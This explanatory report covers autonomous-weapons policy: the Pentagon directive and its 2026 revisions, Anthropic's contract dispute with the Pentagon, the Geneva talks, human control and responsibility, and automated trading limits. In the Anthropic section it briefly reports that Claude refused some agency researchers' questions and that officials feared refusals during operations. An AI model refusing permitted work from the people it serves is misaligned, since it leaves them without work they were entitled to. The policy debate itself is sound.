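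Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision of the directive added a flowchart and a working group to help officials carry out reviews, but imposed no major new limits. Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change" and said in another Breaking Defense report that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

### A loitering munition under the directive

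Suppose the Army buys a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and can circle over an area before it attacks. An operator watching its video sees a tank behind a barn and selects it, and the munition dives at the tank. The munition may steer itself for the last two kilometres, even if the radio link fails, but it is semi-autonomous because a person chose the tank. It needs testing and a legal review but not the senior review.

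Now suppose the operator marks out an area five kilometres wide and tells the munition to search it for tanks for an hour. The operator has chosen only a class of target, leaving the munition to select the tank. The directive lets an operator select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but specifically excludes selecting a general class of targets or a model of tank. The munition is therefore autonomous, and none of the exemptions apply because it is not defending against an incoming attack.

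| What the munition can do | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an operator's manual steering to the target | Outside the directive | No |
| Attack one tank that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack tanks in one formation that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Search an area and attack any tank of a given model | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Either search an area or attack a selected tank, depending on a setting | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

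A munition that searches for tanks would stay in the same category if its operator had an abort button. If the manufacturer sold the munition without a search mode and added one later in a software update, the munition would need the senior review at the time of the update.

Once the officials have approved the search mode, a commander can choose the area, the hour and the type of target, and the munition can strike without further human approval. These preset limits may be enough in an empty desert where every tank belongs to the enemy. They offer much less protection if a friendly unit drives into the area after launch or a family is sheltering beside a tank, because no person has to look at the target before the munition hits it.

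### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what American forces attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it and described it in a story carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The doctrine also says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

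These passages come from a chapter on the future of targeting, so they are closer to a forecast than to permission for a particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI but doesn't provide them.

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. Under the memorandum, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and AI systems must be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. A system with a human on the loop could meet that requirement even if that person approved nothing beforehand. The memorandum does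 not repeat the directive's phrase about human judgement.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict American access to its bases. In July Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions, because people still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

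The deadline for the update was 3 September. No revised directive had turned up in news searches by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. By law the secretary must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but that would not necessarily make the new text public. The 2023 version is still the best available guide to the policy.

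The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to provide drones and robots to all the armed forces. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, Hegseth announced it on 30 September, saying that war was changing faster than "the process to support it". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

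It is unclear how much of this needs approval from Congress. Vincent writes that creating a new command requires legislation, while the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under existing law but may need Congress to grant its special budget and purchasing powers.

The command would not by itself remove people from targeting decisions, since a person can pilot a drone remotely and choose every target. But its planners also intend to test and field new systems faster, and the Army wants "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028. Careful testing and two rounds of senior review take time, so officials will face pressure to shorten them or use the waiver.

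### Is a human always in the loop?

When Bloomberg asked about the targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

The doctrine partly supports the official's statement as a description of current practice, because it also describes today's systems as having a human in the loop. But air defences with an automatic mode can already select and fire at targets, so the statement is accurate only if "AI technologies" excludes these older systems or if nobody uses the automatic mode.

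The documents don't support the statement as a promise about the future. The directive provides a way to approve weapons that choose their own targets, and under the doctrine AI is expected to initiate more actions. The statement's meaning also depends on what counts as a "critical operational decision". If it is launching the loitering munition, a human is in the loop even when the munition spends the next hour choosing a tank by itself. If it is choosing the tank, the directive allows the Pentagon to field a weapon that breaks the official's promise.

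### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models for the Pentagon's classified networks, tried to set a stricter limit through its contract. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Under the directive, senior officials could approve the munition that searches for tanks, but Anthropic's terms would still have barred the use of Claude in it.

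After negotiations failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the government to stop its contractors from using the company's products. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, describes the evidence the government relied on. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and the company had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. One can also argue that officials who answer to voters should make decisions about lawful military operations, and that a company should not be able to overrule them.

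Anthropic said the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about how AI should be used. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, supported the company in a court filing on 20 October. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they pointed out that Hegseth announced the decision four days before his formal determination on 3 March, and they called his reasons a pretext. They also warned that companies would be reluctant to set safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for any safeguard it disliked.

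The courts have split. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one of the laws was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, as reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account that criticizes the ruling, explains that the judges did not require malicious intent. They found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

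Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands unless the court rehears the case and Anthropic wins.

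The Pentagon can't rewrite a contract alone, which gives contracts one advantage over the directive as a control. But a contract covers only one company's models, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that accepts its terms. A supplier may also struggle to find out what a customer is doing on a classified network.

The June memorandum makes such limits even harder to set. Under it, agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, apart from temporary exceptions. A company can still refuse to sell its models to the Pentagon, but if it sells them, it is unlikely to keep a veto over their use.

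### Who decides what is appropriate

There is a good case for a flexible standard. A crew facing a salvo of missiles may not have time to approve each shot, while an operator looking for tanks near a village may have several minutes to check each one. A rule strict enough to protect the village could leave a base undefended. Requiring human approval also doesn't guarantee good judgement, as the Patriot crew showed when it fired on the Tornado. Even without a strict rule, the armed forces have strong reasons to avoid weapons that might kill their own troops.

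The objection to the directive is that the Pentagon decides what "appropriate" means, approves its own weapons, and can waive the senior review or rewrite the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Outsiders also have almost no way to tell how strict the reviews are. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review since it began in 2012. In 2023, a Pentagon official would not say whether any had. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or perhaps the reviews were secret.

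The objection is more convincing, though it doesn't require the same rule for every weapon. The Pentagon's own interests are a reasonable safeguard against friendly fire, which kills its own people, but they protect foreign civilians less well. The directive also sets no minimum for "appropriate" human judgement, so officials could gradually accept less of it as weapons got faster without breaking the directive.

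Congress has begun to provide some oversight. The defence secretary must report to the defence committees each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and must notify Congress of any waiver. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate bill that would write into law the requirement for human judgement and some of the testing duties. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the requirement by itself, but it would still largely decide what satisfies it, because the bill does not define human judgement. A stricter law could require a person to look at each target before a strike wherever civilians might be present, with an exception for incoming missiles.

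## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive binds only the American armed forces. Since 2014 diplomats have also tried to agree on international rules, at meetings in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its protocols cover blinding lasers, incendiary weapons and, in Amended Protocol II, mines. The Convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and India. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

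The first meetings were informal, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Many states wanted to start negotiating binding rules at the 2021 Review Conference, a meeting that examines the whole treaty every five years. Russia did not want to commit itself in advance and the United States preferred a non-binding text, according to Stern's German news report *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The parties therefore sent the subject back to the experts. In 2023 they gave the group three years to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, called for additional talks in New York,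 according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024).

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. One version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is dated 18 December 2025. The group adopted the final version in the early hours of 5 September 2026, having stopped the clock the evening before so that the session would formally end on time.

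The December draft describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand, so a munition programmed to look for tanks counts even though a person chose tanks as the type of target.

By the last session the text also exempted weapons that attack a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have chosen. The exemption would cover fire-and-forget missiles, which home in by themselves on a target the operator selected. Delegates spent much of the session on the order of the words. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript made by speech recognition, Bangladesh feared that a person might choose the group and leave the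 machine to choose its members, so it preferred "a group of specific targets". Ireland worried that the longer a weapon operates, the less an operator's original judgement about the target is worth.

On 4 September the chair put on record how the group understood the phrase. According to the United Nations transcript, the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group of targets themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. The exception does not apply if the weapon works out which objects in a class to attack. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction. The chair's explanation answers Bangladesh fairly well, but it doesn't cover time, so Ireland's point still stands. For example, a column of tanks that an officer selects at noon may be parked in a village by four o'clock.

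The chair stressed that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it "is capable of" doing. The group did not adopt proposals to define autonomous weapons by the purpose they were designed for. A drone with an autonomous mode is therefore an autonomous weapon even if its owner says it is meant for remote piloting.

### Human judgement and control

Under the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to make sure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. States should achieve this through five measures:

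- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
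- a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects.

None of these five measures requires a person to approve individual strikes. Most are preset limits or ways to stop the weapon. Campaigners who wanted a person to decide on every attack had therefore already lost that argument by December, and in September they were defending the limits.

They also lost some of those. This table compares the December draft with the text, as the chair, several delegations and Human Rights Watch described it after the final session.

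| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | Can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Is capable of this; exception for a specific target or group that people chose |
| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law the weapon's use must comply with | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
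| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Removed |
| Making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | States shall refrain, except for small numbers for training and countermeasures | Removed |
| Design and development | The prohibitions and measures apply to both | References removed |
| Weapons changing their own mission parameters | Not significantly, without human intervention | Left for later, according to France |
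| Restriction to military objects | Included | Removed by July 2026 |

The change of word order in the second row was deliberate. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group that week, had urged states to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control". In the phrase that American and Turkish delegates used for the new text, only the judgement has to be human. A government could reasonably argue that a software limit is a form of control, although how good the limit is depends on the person who set it.

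In another United Nations transcript, from 3 September, the chair explained why he had dropped the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but accepted it. The American delegate said his government's main concern was legal accuracy, since the states present had joined different treaties.

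Other cuts came later and are harder to explain the same way. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. A requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable was added after December and removed in the last hours. Delegates disagree about how much practical guidance remains. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair told the parties that the text specifies how people exercise control, while Panama regretted that guidance on this was missing, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

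The most damaging change is probably the removal of the ban on weapons that alter their own mission parameters. A limit of one hour and five square kilometres does little good if the software is allowed to extend it. France wants the experts to return to the subject, and the United States wants more work on when states should review a weapon after modifying it.

Human Rights Watch still considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. According to a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the text does little more than restate existing humanitarian law. Both views can be right, because a shared definition is useful to negotiators even when the rules attached to it are already law.

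### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued from two premises that it expected most people to accept: that a machine should not use force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a button because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, does not really control anything. It chose the word "meaningful" to start a discussion about how much control would be enough.

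"Meaningful human control" is easy to support because the phrase is so open to interpretation. China has consistently said that autonomous weapons must stay under such control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. But in a 2022 working paper China listed the features of an unacceptable weapon, and one of them is that nobody can stop it once it has started, which is true of hardly any weapon an army would want to buy.

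The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) defined the term more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted a theory of free will on which people control their actions if they respond to reasons and the actions are their own. On their account, a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

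Suppose an officer sends a loitering munition to spend an hour searching a valley for enemy tanks. After 50 minutes it finds one and dives. The crew climbed out ten minutes earlier and are standing beside the tank with their hands up.

The officer wanted to destroy tanks that threatened her troops. She also had reasons not to attack surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects, and would have called off the strike if she had seen them. The munition responds to a tank's shape and heat and cannot recognise surrender, so it fails the tracking condition. It would have failed even if the crew had been inside and ready to fire, because the condition depends on how the munition would have behaved if the facts had been different. A strike can therefore have exactly the result the officer wanted and still not be under her control in this sense.

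Tracing depends on what people knew. If the officer's training had covered the munition's inability to recognise surrender, the strike traces back to her. But she may have learned from her manual only that the munition identifies tanks reliably, and the engineer who knew its limits may not have known that anyone would use it where crews were surrendering. Each would then have half of the understanding that the condition requires, and it is doubtful that the condition can be met when that understanding is split between two people.

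She could have more control without a more advanced weapon if the search lasted only ten minutes, covered only ground that a scout drone was watching, and could be stopped with a working abort button. The facts would have much less time to change, and she could act on any change she saw. This is why the December draft's limits on time and area matter so much to control.

On this account, human approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The Patriot crew that fired on the British Tornado approved the launch, but their screen did not show the one fact they cared about. A munition that could recognise surrender might track an officer's reasons better than a remote pilot with a poor picture. The theory's weakness is that it sets no threshold. No weapon will track every reason, and a treaty that required it to track the "relevant" ones would leave each army to decide which those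 were. The two conditions seem more useful to engineers and trainers than to a court, which can apply a one-hour limit far more easily.

### Who is responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. He starts from the premise that war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He then considers three candidates for that responsibility when a machine learns from experience and makes its own choices.

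If the programmers warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong target, the army accepted the risk. If the machine has also learned things that they did not teach it, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer gave the order, but the more the machine chooses for itself, the less her order determines what happens. Sparrow thinks that punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Since he finds no one who can fairly be held responsible, he concludes that it would be unethical to use such weapons. He compares them with child soldiers, who are not fully responsible for their acts and whose commanders don't fully control them.

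The strongest reply is that commanders are responsible for the weapons they deploy. If the officer knew the munition was unpredictable, she made a reckless choice by sending it into a valley where people might surrender. Sparrow's comparison supports this reply, since most people readily blame an adult who gives a child a rifle. If she had good evidence that the munition was reliable and it failed anyway, the deaths were an accident, as when a bomb's steering fin jams. Armies have accidents with every weapon, and few people think this makes all weapons unethical.

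I think the reply defeats the general argument, at least for weapons as simple as the munition, but not a narrower version about the law. The International Criminal Court generally convicts people of war crimes only if they acted with intent and knowledge, so an officer who was careless might escape conviction. Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they failed to stop their subordinates from committing, but a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The officer's state may still owe compensation, which helps the victims' families but doesn't identify a person who did wrong.

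The December draft deals with responsibility mostly by declaring that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Sparrow could accept this as law and still ask whether it was fair to the officer. The draft's practical measures go further towards an answer: understandable controls, clear instructions, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the experts in March that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Blaming the officer would be fair if she had known the munition's limits and had been able to stop it. If she had neither the knowledge nor the means, blaming her would mostly protect the people who gave her the munition.

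### Checking that a person decided

Compliance with even a clear rule requiring human control would be hard to verify. For example, a drone with a camera, a warhead and software that recognises vehicles might have two modes. In remote mode, it sends video to a pilot and waits for a command. In autonomous mode, it attacks the first vehicle that matches its instructions. The hardware is the same in both, and a soldier may be able to switch modes from a menu. An inspector could therefore count every drone in a warehouse without learning how their owner planned to use them.

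Removing the recognition software would settle the matter, but armies have good reason to keep it. When an enemy jams the radio link, the software lets the drone finish attacking a target the pilot has already chosen. Inspecting the code would help only until the next update, and states would resist inspection. In September, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the experts' text should require anyone to share source code or training data.

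Even after a strike, it can be hard to tell whether a weapon acted on its own. Fortune (2021) cited a UN report on Libya's civil war that found that a Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, had probably tracked and targeted fleeing fighters autonomously. The manufacturer has said that the drone attacks only when an operator gives the command. Both claims could be true of the same model in different modes, and the wreckage might not show which mode was on. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often does not show how much people were involved in particular attacks.

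The best-known remedy is an engagement log, a record of each attack showing who gave the command and what information they had. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep such logs in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). To protect military secrets, an army would keep the record itself and give an international body only a "hash", a short code computed from the file. Changing even one character of the file would produce a different code. If someone later questioned a strike, the army could open the record, and the body could recompute the code to check that nobody had edited the record.

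This would make it much harder to invent a human decision after a scandal. But an army could still enter a false record at the time, or fail to log a strike at all. A munition that destroys itself has to send its data back first, and jamming may prevent that. A log can also show that someone pressed a button without showing that they thought about it, though a thousand approvals that each took one second would suggest that they didn't.

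Another option is to build the drone so that its warhead cannot arm without a coded message from the pilot, as with a permissive action link. This is a stronger control than a menu setting, but jamming would then disable the weapon, so its owner would be tempted to remove the lock in wartime. The December draft contains neither remedy. Under it, states would investigate their own incidents without outside inspection. Logs would therefore mainly help governments that want to show they comply or to supervise their own troops.

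### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and limit. It would restrict the rest. The experts' text does not include the ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that covers any system triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", the same terms as in the Mine Ban Treaty.

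The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank remains a military objective, whereas a bus is one only while it carries troops and may be full of schoolchildren by the time the weapon detects it. Since 2021 the ICRC has also called for limits on how long, how widely and how often such a weapon may attack, and for it to be kept away from civilians and supervised by people who can step in.

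One obvious objection to a ban is that enemy soldiers are lawful targets. If a machine could tell them from civilians better than a frightened conscript can, banning it might lead to more civilian deaths. Russia similarly argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The ICRC replies that it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces and criminals might get hold of them.

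The ICRC has the better case for now, because nobody has shown that a machine can reliably recognise surrender, whereas the harm from victim-activated mines is well documented. But the ICRC's distinction between people and objects protects people less than it seems to. The munition in the valley was searching for a tank, which is military by nature, so the ban on targeting people would not have covered it. Only a limit on how long the munition could operate, or a person monitoring it, could have saved the crew.

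### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November for the Seventh Review Conference and finished early on the 21st after talking through the night. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within one year. By September, 70 of the 128 parties had supported negotiations, but a majority was not enough to start them.

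Russia and the United States opposed binding rules. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that humanitarian law already applies in full to these weapons, that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The American delegation asked for several more years of technical work and a voluntary exchange of information about states' practices. Both governments prefer national guidelines, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says they oppose binding rules because both are developing such weapons and want more freedom to act.

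Other states were also cautious. Türkiye said that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and India wanted a mandate that left enough time and did not stigmatise new technology. France was willing to negotiate but ready to accept less.

The Russian argument is correct but incomplete. An army that sends a munition into a crowded market breaks existing law, whether a person or a machine chose the target. But existing law does not set a maximum time for a munition to search, or specify whether it may select people as targets. Two armies can both claim to comply while following very different practices, and a new protocol could settle such points in advance. The American request for more technical work is also reasonable, although delegates who want the mission-parameter rule settled might ask why it was dropped from the text.

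The conference gave the experts another two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Disputes over procedure kept the conference from reviewing the Convention itself.

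Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that it fell short of the binding agreement Secretary-General António Guterres wanted by the end of 2026, but said such an agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and, according to Anews, urged states to prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk.

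Nakamitsu's description seems generous. The experts' previous mandate was also to write parts of an instrument without deciding its legal form, and the new one still postpones that decision. The main advance is that the parties now expect a complete instrument by a fixed date. They will start from a weaker text than the one under discussion in August, and any of the 128 parties can still refuse to make the instrument binding.

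Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Geneva talks. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots has named the Assembly as a possible forum. The countries that wanted to ban landmines also left the consensus system. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks, partly because the Geneva forum includes the major military powers. A treaty without those powers could make autonomous weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use, but it would not bind Russia or the United States.

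## Trading algorithms: limits enforced at machine speed

Financial regulators have required pre-set limits on automated trading for more than a decade, while diplomats argue over how long a munition may search for a target. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares may give the job to a program, which divides the sale into thousands of small orders and chooses the time, price and size of each. A person decides on the sale, but nobody approves the individual orders. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that trading is algorithmic under EU law if a computer determines any part of an order beyond where to send it.

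In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice the fault, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. People cannot review orders at that speed, so the SEC requires brokers to have automatic checks that block bad orders before they reach an exchange.

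### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because a technician forgot to update one server. The SEC reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router filled each customer's order by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges. For a new trading programme that began on 1 August, Knight wrote code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had not used since 2003. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In the last days of July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

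On the eighth server, the setting still switched on Power Peg. That function originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the old code. Power Peg therefore kept sending child orders after it had filled the customers' orders.

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9.30 a.m. From about 8.01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. In about 45 minutes of trading, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. Senior staff saw a large position building at the opening but could not quickly tell where it came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the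 new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged just over $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, or about $170,000 a second.

People were on the loop throughout, but Knight's main risk monitor depended on someone watching it, did not display the limits for each account, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing happened when the account exceeded it. At the morning's average pace, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that limit would have tripped within the first second. Even a block set at $20 million would have tripped in about eight seconds. If Knight had then lost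 the same proportion of that $20 million position as it did of the actual one, the accident would have cost it about $1.4 million.

Knight had automatic checks, but most of them examined orders before they reached the router, where the fault was. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits, but Knight had not applied this technique at the last point before orders reached the market.

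### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two years earlier, American share prices had fallen more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote it at length and add their own analysis of the trading records.

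At 2.32 p.m., on a day when markets were already volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program had a pre-set limit, a target of selling 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, but no limit on price or time. Much of the volume that afternoon came from fast trading firms reselling contracts they had just bought, so heavy volume did not mean, as it usually does, that buyers were plentiful. The reselling raised the volume, so the program could sell faster while longer-term buyers were disappearing.

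By 2.45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen 5.1%. Offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. At its average pace, the program alone could have filled all of those offers in about 23 seconds.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not carry any out (IFM, 2011). Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

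CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to place the orders that led to the recovery. The company has an interest in saying so, and a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. But the explanation fits the timing well. The fund's program kept selling until 2.51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so prices did not recover merely because the seller had stopped. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the fast trading firms did not cause the crash but made it worse, and they recommend wider use of short pauses. Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting trading programs place new orders.

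The pause applied only to futures. Shares such as Procter & Gamble kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover, according to CME Group's own account of the day. Stock exchanges also had different rules for slowing trading. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said this had made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2.40 prices, some at a penny a share.

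The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They decided after the crash to cancel only trades priced more than 60% away from pre-crash levels, so someone who had sold at half price had to accept the loss. CME Group asked for uniform standards that traders would know in advance.

### The checks on an order

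The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. The rule ended "naked" access, in which some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the brokers' names without the brokers checking them.

Suppose a hedge fund trades through a broker that lets it buy up to $50 million of shares a day. The fund's program has bought $49.9 million and now sends an order for another $200,000. The broker's computer rejects the order because it would bring the total to $50.1 million. It also rejects orders with an implausible price or size, orders that look like accidental duplicates, and orders for shares that the fund may not trade. The fund's program is still running and can try again, but the broker's computer will reject any new purchase that would exceed the limit.

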